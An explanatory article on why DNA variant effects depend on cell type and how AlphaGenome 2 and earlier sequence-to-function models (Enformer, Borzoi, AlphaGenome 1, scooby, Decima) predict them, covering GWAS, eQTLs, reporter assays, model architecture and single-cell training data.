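# How AlphaGenome 2 predicts the effects of DNA variants in individual cell types and states

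## Why the effect of a DNA variant depends on the cell

The human genome is a string of about 3 billion DNA letters (A, C, G and T), and nearly every cell in a person's body carries the same string. A variant is a position at which people differ, most often by a single letter. Each version of a variant is an allele, and a person usually inherits one allele from each parent. Most variants have no noticeable effect, but some raise or lower the risk of a disease, and many of those act only in certain kinds of cell. A geneticist can therefore know the exact change in the sequence without knowing its effect or where in the body it acts.

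### How cells use the same DNA differently

A gene is a stretch of DNA that a cell copies into RNA. For the most familiar genes, the RNA serves as a template for a protein. A gene's expression is the amount of RNA that a cell makes from it. Protein-coding DNA makes up 2% of the genome (Kohli and Avsec, 2026, *AlphaGenome Atlas*). The other 98% is non-coding DNA, which contains the scattered stretches that control when and how strongly a cell expresses each gene.

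A promoter sits at the start of a gene, where the machinery that copies DNA into RNA assembles. An enhancer raises a gene's expression from a distance, sometimes hundreds of thousands of letters away, because the DNA folds and brings the enhancer close to the promoter. Both depend on transcription factors, proteins that attach to particular short patterns of letters and increase or decrease the copying. A variant that changes one letter of such a pattern can make a transcription factor bind more tightly or hardly at all, which may change the gene's expression.

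Transcription factors also have to be able to reach the DNA, which cells wind around proteins called histones to form chromatin. Chromatin accessibility is how easily other proteins can reach a stretch of DNA, which depends on how loosely it is packed. Laboratories measure it with ATAC-seq, which uses an enzyme that cuts mainly exposed DNA. Histone marks are chemical tags on histones, such as H3K27ac, which is typical of active enhancers and promoters. DNA methylation is a chemical tag on the DNA itself, and heavy methylation of a promoter usually accompanies a silent gene.

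After the copying, the cell splices the new RNA by cutting out some segments and joining the rest. Variants can disturb this step too. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a variant that created a false splice site, which added an abnormal extension to the protein.

A macrophage (an immune cell that swallows microbes and debris) and a neuron have the same enhancers in their DNA but different sets of transcription factors. Macrophages make a factor called PU.1, which can bind to DNA and start to loosen the chromatin around it, letting other factors in. Neurons make little PU.1. The difference is large enough that Nott and colleagues used PU.1 to separate microglia, the brain's resident macrophages, from other cells in samples of human cortex, as the review *Hooked Up from a Distance* describes. Some of the enhancers they mapped had the chemical signs of an enhancer only in microglia. A variant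 in such an enhancer can change a gene's expression in microglia but have no effect in neighboring neurons.

Inherited disease risk is also concentrated in the regulatory DNA of particular cell types. Nott and colleagues found that the risk of Alzheimer's disease is most concentrated in microglia enhancers. *Genetic risk for neurodegenerative conditions is linked to disease-specific microglial pathways* reports that schizophrenia risk is strongly concentrated in regulatory DNA active in neurons, and less strongly in regulatory DNA active in oligodendrocytes, the cells that insulate nerve fibres.

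Cells of the same type can express different genes. For example, a macrophage that has just encountered bacteria expresses genes that are nearly silent in a resting macrophage. Biologists call such temporary or partial conditions cell states, and a variant can have an effect in one state but not in another.

### What an average over a tissue hides

The traditional way to measure expression is to extract together the RNA from all the cells in a piece of tissue and count it. The results, called bulk data, are an average over every cell in the sample.

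Some invented numbers illustrate the cost. Suppose that every cell in a tissue expresses a gene at 100 units, and that a variant doubles the gene's expression in one cell type, which makes up 5% of the cells. In people with the variant, that cell type is at 200 and the other 95% of cells are still at 100. The tissue average is

0.05 × 200 + 0.95 × 100 = 105.

Suppose all cells start at the same expression level. If a variant changes expression by 100% in 5% of them, the measured average changes by only 5%. More generally, if expression changes by a factor *f* in a fraction *p* of the cells, the average changes by a factor of 1 + *p*(*f* − 1).

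A small effect takes many people to detect. The number of donors that a study needs grows roughly with the inverse square of the effect's size. If the noise were the same in both kinds of measurement, an effect 20 times smaller would therefore call for about 400 times as many donors. (Measurements on a rare cell type are usually noisier, which takes back part of that advantage.)

The dilution disappears if the 5% are the only cells that express the gene, because doubling their expression then doubles the average, from 5 to 10. But the bulk measurement still would not show which cells were responsible, or even that any cell had changed its expression. A variant that made the rare cells twice as common, without changing expression in any cell, would also raise the average from 5 to 10. *Efficient and accurate mixed model association tool for single-cell eQTL analysis* calls it "virtually impossible"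 to tell these two cases apart with bulk data from mixed cell types. Bulk data can also miss a variant's effect entirely if the variant raises expression in one cell type and lowers it in another, because the average may not change.

Single-cell methods avoid the mixing by labelling the molecules from each cell with a barcode before counting them. scRNA-seq does this for RNA, and scATAC-seq does it for open chromatin. Each cell yields few molecules, so for most genes the count in any one cell is zero or close to it. Researchers therefore often add up the counts from all cells of one type, which gives a pseudobulk. In the example above, the pseudobulk for the rare cell type would show the full rise from 100 to 200.

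### Why an association seldom names its cause

Most of what geneticists know about common disease variants comes from genome-wide association studies (GWAS), which test, one variant at a time across the genome, whether an allele is more common in people with a disease than in people without it. These studies have found hundreds of thousands of associations with diseases and other traits, and over 90% of the variants lie in non-coding DNA (Reales, Pullin and colleagues, 2026, *Design and interpretation of eQTL-GWAS colocalisation studies*). For these non-coding variants, there is no altered protein to suggest how they affect the trait.

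A GWAS identifies a region of DNA rather than the specific variant that causes a disease. People inherit DNA in long blocks, so nearby variants tend to be inherited together, a pattern called linkage disequilibrium. If one variant in a block causes a disease, its neighbours will also be more common in patients, even if they don't contribute to the disease.

The size of the problem depends on the correlation *r* between two variants. If the causal variant has an expected association score (a z-score) of *Z*, a non-causal neighbour has an expected score of *r* × *Z*. For example, if *Z* = 10 and *r* = 0.98, the neighbour's expected score is 9.8, and it will outscore the causal variant by chance in about one study in six. Real blocks may contain dozens of such neighbours.

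Fine-mapping is a statistical method that combines the association scores with the correlations between variants to estimate the probability that each variant is the cause. The result is usually a credible set, a short list of variants whose probabilities add up to, say, 99%. When two variants always occur together, fine-mapping can only split the probability between them, and recruiting more people with the same pattern of inheritance does not help distinguish them.

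A stretch of chromosome 21 is called a "gene desert" because it has no protein-coding genes, but the common allele there raises the risk of five inflammatory diseases, including inflammatory bowel disease. According to Stankey and Lee (2025), in *The role of ETS2 in macrophage inflammation*, geneticists had known of the association for more than ten years before Stankey, Bourges and colleagues (2024) worked out the mechanism in *A disease-associated gene desert directs macrophage inflammation through ETS2*. Their fine-mapping of a large bowel-disease GWAS could not narrow the signal beyond seven variants, because the candidates were too tightly correlated. Earlier studies had proposed several nearby genes, and the association itself did not show which cell type was involved.

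To get from a variant to a gene, researchers look for eQTLs (expression quantitative trait loci), places where a variant is statistically associated with the expression of a gene. The basic test is a regression across donors:

expression = *a* + *b* × (number of copies of the allele) + noise,

where the number of copies is 0, 1 or 2, and *b* is the change in expression per copy. A positive *b* means that the allele goes with higher expression, so an eQTL gives a direction as well as a gene. If a disease association and an eQTL appear to come from the same causal variant, a match that geneticists call colocalisation, the gene becomes a suspect.

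Linkage disequilibrium complicates eQTL studies just as it does GWAS, and many GWAS signals have no matching eQTL. Reales and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million colocalisation tests from a public database and found a match for only half of the GWAS signals. In their own analysis of immune diseases, the share was 34%. In the public database, 47% of the matched signals were ambiguous because they pointed to two or more genes. The researchers think that in most of these cases one stretch of DNA really does regulate several genes. That may well be right, but it does not show which gene drives the disease.

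A large sample is no substitute for studying the right cells. Of the immune-disease signals that had a match, 48% matched only in data from sorted or single cells and 15% matched only in whole blood, even though the largest whole-blood study had over 30,000 participants and the finest-grained studies had under 1,000. Sample size still matters, since that blood study supplied more matching genes than any other dataset and was often the only source of a match for rarer variants.

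### Why single-cell data have not settled the matter

Biologists have now measured many millions of single cells, mostly to catalogue cell types. Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues note in *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states* that these atlases typically sample too few donors to map genetic effects directly. Measuring a variant's effect in each cell type requires comparing many carriers of each allele, and a million cells from ten donors contain only ten genomes.

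Some single-cell studies do recruit enough people to look for eQTLs. The OneK1K study, described in the review *eQTL Studies*, sequenced 1.27 million blood cells from 982 donors and found 26,597 eQTLs across 14 immune cell types, most with effects specific to a cell type. Yin and colleagues divided immune cells more finely, into 73 subsets. According to *Charting immune variation through genetics and single-cell genomics*, nearly 29% of the genes with an eQTL in their study had one in only a single cell type, and 55% of the variants that affected chromatin accessibility did so in only a single cell type. These percentages probably overstate how many effects are limited to one cell type, because studies have less power to detect effects in rarer cell types and may miss them there. Even so, they suggest that one map per tissue is not enough.

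Even the largest studies of this kind, such as TenK10K, leave big gaps. Gayoso and colleagues write that these studies do not clearly separate causal variants from correlated neighbours, lack the statistical power to measure the effects of rare variants, and cover few tissues.

Rare variants have too few carriers to study well. Among 1,000 donors, about two people will carry an allele with a frequency of 0.1%, which is too few for a regression to estimate its effect reliably. Some tissues are also hard to collect, such as brain tissue from living people, while blood is easy to obtain. GTEx, a large tissue project, profiled 53 tissues across nearly 1,000 people, but its eQTL maps are based mainly on bulk measurements.

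Detecting some eQTLs also requires sampling cells in the right state. In a study of the gut, *Cell-type-resolved genetic variation shapes inflammatory bowel disease risk*, Alegbe, Harris and colleagues (2026) found some eQTLs that became active only during inflammation, so a survey of healthy volunteers would have missed them (discussed in Tearle and James, 2026, *Genetic Risk Meets the Intestinal Barrier*).

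### What laboratory tests can add

Experiments can change the DNA and measure the result, which association studies cannot do. The method that covers the most variants is the massively parallel reporter assay. Researchers synthesise thousands of short pieces of DNA, typically 150 to 300 letters long, and attach each to a reporter gene with its own barcode. They put these into living cells and measure how much RNA carries each barcode. If two pieces differ only at the variant, any difference in RNA is due to the variant.

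Stankey and colleagues used this assay to narrow down the seven candidate variants on chromosome 21. They had already found that the region contained an enhancer specific to macrophages and their precursors, the monocytes, so they ran the assay in inflammatory macrophages from several donors. They found one 442-letter hotspot of enhancer activity, which contained three of the candidates. Two of these had no effect, but the third, rs2836882, had the strongest effect of any candidate, and its risk allele increased expression. In macrophages from people with one copy of each allele, PU.1 bound the risk allele more than four times as much as the other. This is good evidence because both alleles were in the same cells, under the same conditions.

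The assay could not show which gene the enhancer controlled. To find out, the group used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to cut the enhancer out of monocytes, then exposed the cells to inflammatory signals. Expression of the gene *ETS2* rose far less than in unedited cells, while the deletion did not change the expression of two other candidate genes. *ETS2* was the most distant candidate, around 290,000 letters away. The deletion removed about 1,850 letters at once, so it could not have identified the variant. Linking the variant to a gene and a cell type required both experiments, the binding data and the right cells, and the paper still calls the variant "putative".

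Few associations have a worked-out mechanism. In 2024, Stankey and colleagues counted fewer than 10 among the more than 240 regions associated with inflammatory bowel disease. Reporter assays are fast, but they test DNA outside its native chromatin. They also usually pair short fragments with a minimal promoter instead of the gene's own. Guttman, Krupkin and Ahituv (2026) tried to reduce this limitation in *Massively parallel reporter assays for CYP3A4 enhancer variants alongside their native promoter* by including the real promoter of CYP3A4, a drug-metabolism gene. Genome editing keeps the DNA in its native location, but it is slow and works only in cells that researchers can grow and edit. In *Integrating natural and engineered genetic variations to decode regulatory influence*, Tardaguila (2026) combined genetic engineering with data on natural variation to study 94 non-coding variants,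 and traced the influence of 22 of them on blood traits through gene expression.

By comparison, the genome has about 9 billion possible single-letter changes (three alternatives at each of 3 billion positions), and each could behave differently in hundreds of cell types and states. No laboratory will test them all, which is why it is useful to predict their effects from the sequence.

Google DeepMind released AlphaGenome 2, the successor to AlphaGenome 1, on 11 November 2026. Gayoso, Latysheva and colleagues (2026) present it in *AlphaGenome 2* as a DNA sequence model that connects single-cell biology with human genetics. The model takes in one million letters of human or mouse DNA and a condition, which is the tissue, cell line, cell type or cell state the user is interested in. It predicts laboratory measurements of that DNA in that condition, including gene expression, chromatin accessibility,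 histone marks, transcription factor binding, DNA methylation and splicing. The difference between its predictions for two alleles estimates the variant's effect in that condition.

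## What bulk-tissue sequence models predict and where they blur cell types

AlphaGenome 2 is a sequence-to-function model, a neural network that predicts laboratory measurements from DNA. Each predicted track is one measurement along the genome, such as the amount of RNA copied from each position in liver, or the openness of the chromatin at each position in a cultured cell line. Researchers train these models by giving them stretches of the reference genome (the standard human sequence), comparing the predicted tracks with the measured ones, and adjusting the models' weights (internal numbers) to reduce the error.

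In this training, the network learns from the contrast between thousands of places in one genome, some with a PU.1 binding site or a splice site and some without, and needs no list of variants and their effects. Comparing its predictions for two alleles avoids two problems with association studies. Rare variants are as easy to test as common ones because the method needs no carriers, and linkage disequilibrium is not a problem because the user can change one letter without changing its neighbours.

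### From Enformer to AlphaGenome 1

Designers of earlier models had to balance how much DNA a model could read against how detailed its predictions were. SpliceAI and BPNet make a prediction for every letter but read 10,000 letters or fewer, so they miss many enhancers. Enformer (2021) reads about 200,000 letters and Borzoi (2025) about 500,000, but they predict averages over bins of 128 and 32 letters, which can blur a splice site or the footprint of a transcription factor. AlphaGenome 1, which Google DeepMind announced in June 2025, reads a million letters and predicts most kinds of measurement for each letter. Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*.

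The longer input matters because it can include distant enhancers. Enformer's window covers about 100,000 letters on either side of a gene at its center, so it would exclude the macrophage enhancer that controls *ETS2*, which is some 290,000 letters from the gene. In 465 of 471 experimentally confirmed enhancer-gene pairs, the enhancer and gene lie within a million letters of each other. But the model may not properly use an enhancer in its window, and Avsec and colleagues still list enhancers more than 100,000 letters away as a weak point.

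### How AlphaGenome 1 turns letters into tracks

The input is 1,048,576 (2²⁰) letters of DNA and a label for human or mouse. Each letter is encoded as four numbers, a 1 for the letter present and a 0 for each of the other three. The preprint *AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model processes this input.

The first part of the network, the encoder, consists mainly of convolutions. A convolution slides a short window along the sequence and computes a weighted sum of the numbers inside it. Because the weights are the same at every position, a convolution that responds to a pattern of letters will respond to it anywhere. The first window is 15 letters wide, long enough for many transcription factor binding patterns, and the network computes 768 sums at each position. After each of seven stages, the encoder halves the length of the sequence by keeping only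 the larger of each pair of neighbouring values. By the end, the million letters have become 8,192 positions, each representing 128 letters and described by 1,536 numbers.

Convolutions are good at local patterns but slow to connect distant ones, so the next part of the network, a transformer, handles long distances. In each of its nine blocks, every position takes a weighted average of information from all 8,192 positions. The weights depend on what the network has found at both positions and how far apart they are. A position at a promoter can therefore take in information from an enhancer hundreds of thousands of letters away. A side branch keeps a 512-by-512 grid of numbers for pairs of longer segments, which the model uses to predict contact maps. These maps record how often two pieces of DNA touch when the genome folds.

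The decoder then reverses the compression, doubling the number of positions in each of seven stages until there is again one for every letter. Compression loses fine detail, so at each stage the decoder adds back the numbers that the encoder stored at the same resolution. This design is called a U-Net because its diagram is U-shaped. The result is a long list of numbers for each letter. I will call these numbers features, meaning only that they are what the network has computed about that position.

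The last step happens in the output heads, one for each kind of measurement. For most tracks, a head multiplies each feature by a weight that belongs to that track alone and adds up the results:

signal in track *c* = *s*<sub>c</sub> × softplus(*w*<sub>c</sub> · *h* + *b*<sub>c</sub>)

Here *h* is the list of features at a position, *w*<sub>c</sub> is the track's list of weights, *b*<sub>c</sub> and *s*<sub>c</sub> are a learned offset and scale, and the softplus function keeps the output above zero. Heads for histone marks and transcription factor binding work the same way at the coarser 128-letter resolution. Splice junctions need a different calculation because each joins two separate places in the RNA.

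One pass through the network predicts all 5,930 human tracks, or all 1,128 mouse tracks. The human set includes 1,617 tracks for transcription factor binding, 1,116 for histone marks, 667 for RNA sequencing and 472 for chromatin accessibility. The released model is a "student" that learned to reproduce the combined predictions of several separately trained copies. It scores a variant on every track in under a second on one H100 chip.

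### How well it did

Avsec and colleagues compared AlphaGenome 1 with the strongest outside model on each of 26 tests of variant effects, and it matched or beat that model on 25. On the remaining test, a laboratory test of variants that disrupt splicing, the specialised model Pangolin did slightly better. AlphaGenome 1 also did best on 22 of 24 tests of predicting tracks in parts of the genome held back from training.

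AlphaGenome 1's clearest gain was in predicting whether a variant raises or lowers a gene's expression. At a cut-off where 90% of the predicted directions were right, it recovered 41% of the eQTLs from GTEx, compared with 19% for Borzoi. AlphaGenome 1 was much worse at predicting the size of an effect. Across 17,675 eQTLs, the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.50 for signed effects and 0.10 for their sizes alone.

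Distinguishing causal variants from others at a similar distance from the gene was also hard. AlphaGenome 1 did about as well as Borzoi on this task when used directly. When the researchers trained a second, simpler model on AlphaGenome 1's scores for several modalities, the average result rose from 0.68 to 0.75, compared with 0.71 for Borzoi. On this scale, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

AlphaGenome was also weak at predicting differences between cell types. Its model card, *AlphaGenome* on Hugging Face, gives a correlation of 0.79 between predicted and measured contact maps, but 0.42 for the differences between cell types in those maps. For differences in gene expression, the correlation was 0.57, which was 14.7% better than Borzoi but left most of the variation unexplained.

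### Why parallel outputs blur related cells

AlphaGenome 1 has about 450 million weights. About 88% are in the encoder, transformer, decoder and side branch, which do the same calculation for every cell type. The model distinguishes cell types only at the end, through the weights for each cell type's own tracks. A track at single-letter resolution has about 1,500 of these weights.

Leaving aside the final rescaling, a variant that changes the features by Δ*h* changes track *c* by *w*<sub>c</sub> · Δ*h*. The difference between its effects in two cell types is therefore

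(*w*<sub>1</sub> − *w*<sub>2</sub>) · Δ*h*.

If two cell types have nearly the same weights, the model predicts nearly the same effect in both for every variant. Related cell types tend to have similar weights because their measured tracks look alike over most of the genome.

Different weights are not enough either, if the shared features have already merged two things that the cells treat differently. Take an invented example with two tracks, one for resting and one for activated T cells. A gene has a promoter of strength 5 and two enhancers, A and B, each of strength 2. Enhancer A works equally well in both states, while B works mainly in activated cells. If the network has a separate feature for each enhancer, the two outputs might be:

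resting = 5 + 0.5 × A + 0.1 × B = 6.2

activated = 5 + 0.5 × A + 0.6 × B = 7.2

Now suppose that the shared layers have learned only one feature, the total enhancer strength E = A + B = 4. The outputs can still match the measured expression exactly:

resting = 5 + 0.3 × E = 6.2

activated = 5 + 0.55 × E = 7.2

The two networks disagree only when a variant disables one of the enhancers.

| Fall in predicted expression (invented numbers) | Resting | Activated |
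|---|---|---|
| Variant disables A, separate features | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Variant disables A, merged feature | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Variant disables B, separate features | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Variant disables B, merged feature | 0.6 | 1.1 |

The network with the merged feature predicts the same pair of effects for both variants, and its predicted effect of B in resting cells is three times too large. Its predictions for the unaltered gene do not reveal this error.

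Training on other genes, with different mixtures of A and B, would expose the error, but only if the data include cells in which the two enhancers behave differently. AlphaGenome 1 learned mostly from whole tissues and cell lines. A track from whole spleen averages over resting and activated cells, so it does little to teach the network to distinguish A from B. Predicting large differences correctly also reduces the training loss more than predicting small ones, and expression usually varies far more from gene to gene than between two kinds of T cell.

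A network with parallel outputs can still tell cells apart, because 1,500 features can hold a good deal of cell-specific detail. To encourage this in AlphaGenome 1, Avsec and colleagues added a term to the training error for the RNA tracks that measures how well the model predicts the spread of each gene's expression across tissues and cell types. The model separates distant cell types reasonably well.

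A more practical drawback of a fixed list of outputs is that the right cell may not be on it. Avsec and colleagues used AlphaGenome 1 to study mutations that switch on the gene *TAL1* in a leukaemia of T cells. They had no track for the cell in which the leukaemia begins, so they used the closest match available, a related blood precursor. This worked well. For one mutation, the model predicted a new binding site for the transcription factor MYB and higher *TAL1* expression, in line with earlier experiments. Across the RNA tracks, the cancer mutations stood out most from random ones in thymus and blood precursors. But using a substitute cell is risky when the question is how two closely related cells differ.

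### Training on single cells

One response was to replace the tissue averages with single-cell data. The model seq2cells, adapted from Enformer, does this by giving every cell its own output. Its last layer therefore grows with the number of cells, and it has no built-in way to use similarities between cells. Hingerl, Martens and colleagues (2025, *scooby*) tried to train seq2cells on the OneK1K blood study, but they ran out of memory and had to use a sample of 100,000 cells.

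The scooby model starts from a trained Borzoi and replaces its output heads. A separate program summarizes each cell's RNA and open chromatin as a short list of numbers (14 in the main experiment). A small network then converts that list into the weights of the last layer, so similar cells get similar weights. A new cell needs no new output if it resembles cells in the training data. Scooby's developers also fine-tuned Borzoi's shared layers, training them further on the new data with a method that needs little compute because it keeps the original weights fixed and adds small adjustments to them.

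The researchers trained scooby on 63,683 bone marrow cells and tested it on genes left out of training. Within a cell type, the correlation between predicted and measured expression across genes averaged 0.86, the same as Borzoi achieves on bulk data. But a model could score well on this measure without distinguishing cell types, by predicting the same value for a gene in every cell. To isolate the differences between cell types, the researchers subtracted each gene's average and each cell type's average, and the correlation fell to 0.54. On the genes for which they could compare scooby with seq2cells, scooby scored 0.55 on this second measure and seq2cells scored 0.43.

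Two further experiments help show where the improvement came from. Without fine-tuning the shared layers, the score for differences between cell types dropped from 0.54 to 0.50, so the features needed some adapting to single cells. Returning to a fixed list of outputs, one for each cell type's pseudobulk, gave results that were about as good or slightly worse. Generating the last layer from a description of the cell makes the model more flexible, but it seems to do little for accuracy on cell types already in the data. That fits the illustration above, since the generated weights can only use the features the shared layers provide.

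After training on OneK1K, scooby predicted that study's eQTL effects better than Borzoi in every cell type, but it did slightly worse on bulk blood eQTLs from GTEx, with a correlation of 0.45 against Borzoi's 0.47. Some of its advantage on OneK1K may come from having trained on cells from the same study, and from Borzoi's lack of tracks for some of the cell types, for which the researchers used the nearest substitute.

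Scooby also predicted almost no effect for many GTEx variants. Among variants with a predicted change of more than 3.5%, the correlation rose to 0.78, and Scooby predicted the direction correctly for about 92%. Hingerl and colleagues advise users to focus on strong predictions and not to treat a weak one as evidence that a variant has no effect.

Scooby predicted that a variant known to lower expression of the gene *TES* in blood would clearly lower it in monocytes but barely change it in erythroblasts, the precursors of red blood cells. The variant appears to break a binding site for PU.1, a protein that monocytes make but erythroblasts do not.

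Decima, from the biotechnology company Genentech, changed the training data but kept the parallel outputs of earlier models. Its developers, Lal, Karollus and colleagues (2026), argue in *Decoding sequence determinants of gene expression in diverse cellular and disease states* that models trained largely on bulk data from healthy tissues and cell lines have not learned the properties of precise cell types and states. Its model card, *Decima* on Hugging Face, describes it as a fine-tuned version of Borzoi that predicts expression in 8,856 pseudobulks. RNA-Seq Blog reports that it can also help to design regulatory DNA for a chosen cell type. Decima's outputs are much closer to what a single-cell biologist wants than a list of tissues, but it has no output for a cell state that is missing from its list. Decima inspired AlphaGenome 1's extra training term for tissue differences.

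### Giving the model the cell type as an input

The other response was to give the network information about the cell, so that one output could serve many cell types. Scooby does this at the last layer. *A multi-modal transformer for cell type-agnostic regulatory predictions* (Javed et al., 2025) presents EpiBERT, which does it at the input by taking in the cell's chromatin accessibility alongside the DNA. EpiBERT was first trained to fill in hidden parts of the accessibility data, then fine-tuned to predict gene expression. It was about as accurate as Enformer and, unlike Enformer, could make predictions for cell states absent from its training data. But users must first measure accessibility in the cells of interest.

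Corgi is another model that takes the cell's context into account. According to Technology Networks' *AI predicts genome activity across different cell types*, it was built because tools that ignore this context cannot extrapolate beyond their training data.

These models made sequence prediction more flexible, but their gains in accuracy were smaller. Gayoso and colleagues write that neither single-cell training nor conditioning (giving the model the cell type as an input) had, on its own, been shown to improve cell-type specificity or variant prediction substantially over models such as Borzoi and AlphaGenome 1. They were introducing a competing model, so they have an interest in saying this, and scooby's results on OneK1K are a partial counterexample. But scooby did slightly worse on bulk blood, and EpiBERT performed about as well as the older Enformer, which is broadly consistent with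 their claim.

A model that can hardly distinguish the cell types it trained on has little basis for predicting how a new one will differ. AlphaGenome 2 therefore combines single-cell training data with conditioning that affects the calculation from the earliest layers, before the shared features have formed.

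## The training data and the stages of training

Google DeepMind trained AlphaGenome 2 on bulk measurements similar to those used for AlphaGenome 1, on single-cell measurements summed by cell type (pseudobulks), and on the RNA profiles of individual cells. The developers first used the bulk and pseudobulk data to train the network that processes DNA sequences. They used the individual profiles only at the end, after freezing that network, to train a separate part of the model to describe cells.

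### What the measurements cover

AlphaGenome 1's bulk data came from four public projects, according to its page on Hugging Face. ENCODE runs many kinds of assay on tissues and cell lines to find the working parts of the genome, and GTEx measures RNA in tissues from deceased donors. The 4D Nucleome project maps how the genome folds, and FANTOM5 maps where cells start copying genes into RNA. The Broad Institute's *How massive datasets generated at Broad are powering the latest AI models* describes ENCODE and GTEx as the main sources.

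Google DeepMind's *Model output metadata* lists the human tracks for both models. The table leaves out splicing because splicing tracks are counted differently for the two models.

| Human data | AlphaGenome 1 tracks | AlphaGenome 2 tracks | Samples covered by AlphaGenome 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk RNA sequencing | 667 | 738 | 306 |
| Start points of RNA copying (CAGE) | 546 | 550 | 268 |
| Open chromatin, bulk DNase-seq | 305 | 385 | 330 |
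| Open chromatin, bulk ATAC-seq | 167 | 179 | 178 |
| Histone marks | 1,116 | 1,183 | 221 |
| Transcription factor binding | 1,617 | 1,709 | 181 |
| Contact maps | 28 | 73 | 73 |
| DNA methylation | none | 190 | 185 |
| Single-cell RNA, pseudobulk | none | 5,028 | 1,943 |
| Single-cell open chromatin, pseudobulk | none | 731 | 704 |

A "sample" is a distinct tissue, cell line or cell type, and one sample can have many tracks. Nearly all of the growth in training data is in single-cell data. AlphaGenome 1 had RNA sequencing for 285 human samples, while AlphaGenome 2 has single-cell RNA for 1,943. Across the seven bulk assays in the table that both models share, the number of tracks grew by only about 8%, from 4,446 to 4,817. AlphaGenome 2 also dropped PRO-cap, a small assay that had supplied 12 tracks.

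Gayoso and colleagues give a smaller total of 3,977 single-cell RNA and ATAC pseudobulk tracks, from 36 human and mouse studies. The documentation's count is probably higher because it lists RNA from each DNA strand as a separate track. Counting each pair of strands once gives 2,514 human RNA tracks and 731 human ATAC tracks, a total of 3,245, which would leave about 730 for mouse. Many of the 36 studies measured both RNA and open chromatin, which helps the model connect an open enhancer with the expression of a nearby gene.

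The methylation data are also new. They give the fraction of DNA copies that carry the methyl tag at each CpG site, where a C is followed by a G. The data come from both bulk samples and single cells and span 185 human conditions.

For the last stage of training, the developers sampled cells from a pool of 107 million human scRNA-seq profiles. The profiles come from CELLxGENE, a public repository of single-cell studies, and from the human part of DeepMind's own single-cell corpus. They span 68 tissues, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *谷歌DeepMind推出AlphaGenome 2* (2026).

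The last stage of training used 107 million individual cells but did not change the part of AlphaGenome 2 that processes DNA. That part learned about single cells from the pseudobulks. The two datasets overlap because cells from DeepMind's own human corpus contributed to the pseudobulks and were then used again as individual profiles.

### How single cells become a track

To build a pseudobulk, DeepMind used each study's own cell-type labels. It processed the raw data with standard software, added up the counts for all cells with the same label, and normalised the total so that large and small samples were comparable.

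Suppose a study labels four cells as T cells and counts the RNA molecules in each. The numbers are invented, and real samples contain far more cells.

| Cell | Gene X | Gene Y | All genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3,000 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 4,000 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Sum | 3 | 4 | 10,000 |

The unit for single-cell expression is counts per million, which is the gene's share of all the molecules counted, multiplied by a million:

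gene X: 3 ÷ 10,000 × 1,000,000 = 300

gene Y: 4 ÷ 10,000 × 1,000,000 = 400

The model would learn that T cells express both genes at moderate levels, but no cell in the table has both. Cell 3 might be an activated T cell that has switched X on and Y off, or the experiment may have missed a few molecules. If the study had enough such cells for the activated state to be recognised and labelled separately, the activated cells would form one pseudobulk, with X at 750 and Y at 0, and the resting cells would form another, with X at 0 and Y at about 667. At this stage, the model can therefore learn to distinguish only the cell states that have separate labels.

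Adding up the molecules across cells also gives more weight to cells with more RNA. Cell 3 supplies 40% of the molecules, although it is one of four cells. Because the unit is a share of the total, a cell that doubled its output of every gene would look unchanged. If the pseudobulk combines cells from different donors, the differences between donors are also lost, including any effects of their variants.

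The procedure for open chromatin is the same, except that it counts enzyme cuts at each letter of DNA, which produces a true track along the genome. Single-cell RNA data give only one value per gene and strand. The most common scRNA-seq methods read a short piece near one end of each RNA molecule, which is enough to identify the gene but reveals little about how the cell spliced it. The splicing data therefore cover only 227 samples, far fewer than the expression data and down from 282 for AlphaGenome 1.

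Laboratories also measure single cells in different ways. Some use whole cells and others use only the nuclei, which contain more unfinished RNA, and the chemistry also varies. AlphaGenome 2 has a separate track for each combination so that it doesn't treat differences between laboratories' methods as differences between kinds of cell.

### How ontology terms bring the assays together

Studies use different names for the same cells. To match these names, DeepMind used ontologies, which are standard vocabularies that give every term a code and place it in a hierarchy of broader and narrower terms. *Quick start*, Google DeepMind's guide to AlphaGenome 1, names two of them, UBERON for anatomy and the Cell Ontology for cell types. The code for the lung is UBERON:0002048, and the code for the T cell is CL:0000084.

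In AlphaGenome 1, these codes only labeled the outputs. The T-cell code labeled tracks for two kinds of RNA sequencing and, as Google DeepMind's *Navigating data ontologies* shows, another for ATAC-seq. The network had no explicit way to represent that all these tracks came from T cells.

AlphaGenome 2 groups all bulk and pseudobulk measurements that share a code under one reference condition. Each reference condition has a single condition embedding, which is a list of numbers. For T cells, the network uses the same embedding to predict RNA, open chromatin and methylation. If it predicts open chromatin in T cells incorrectly during training, the correction adjusts the embedding that it also uses to predict T-cell RNA. One laboratory's ATAC-seq data can therefore improve predictions of RNA that another laboratory measured in other donors.

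Some conditions combine two codes. The documentation gives the example UBERON:0000178_CL:0000907, which stands for a type of memory T cell found in blood. The same cell type can appear in several tissues, so the 1,943 samples with single-cell RNA cover fewer than 1,943 cell types.

Two samples with the same code may still differ. In AlphaGenome 1's catalogue, for example, the DNase-seq track for lung came from embryonic tissue but has the general code for lung. If a condition combines embryonic chromatin with adult RNA, its embedding has to be a compromise between them. The catalogue also mainly lists tissues, cell lines and cell types. A temporary state gets its own entry only if someone labelled it and a suitable term exists.

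### Pre-training eight models

Training began with eight copies of the network, each with different random weights. Pre-training worked as it did for earlier models, except that each copy received a reference condition along with the stretch of human or mouse DNA. Training adjusted that condition's embedding as well as the network's weights. The error included only assays that had been run in that condition.

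Gayoso and colleagues explain that training AlphaGenome 2 takes more work than training AlphaGenome 1 because the new model predicts for only one condition at a time. The human genome can be divided into about 3,000 windows of a million letters, so covering each window once for each of the 1,943 samples with single-cell RNA would take nearly 6 million passes.

AlphaGenome 2 learns from only two genomes, human and mouse, as did AlphaGenome 1, built by Avsec and colleagues. In a conference talk on the first model, Adam Kosiorek, who worked on both, called it remarkable that it had trained on just two independent examples. The new data for AlphaGenome 2 show the same DNA in more kinds of cell.

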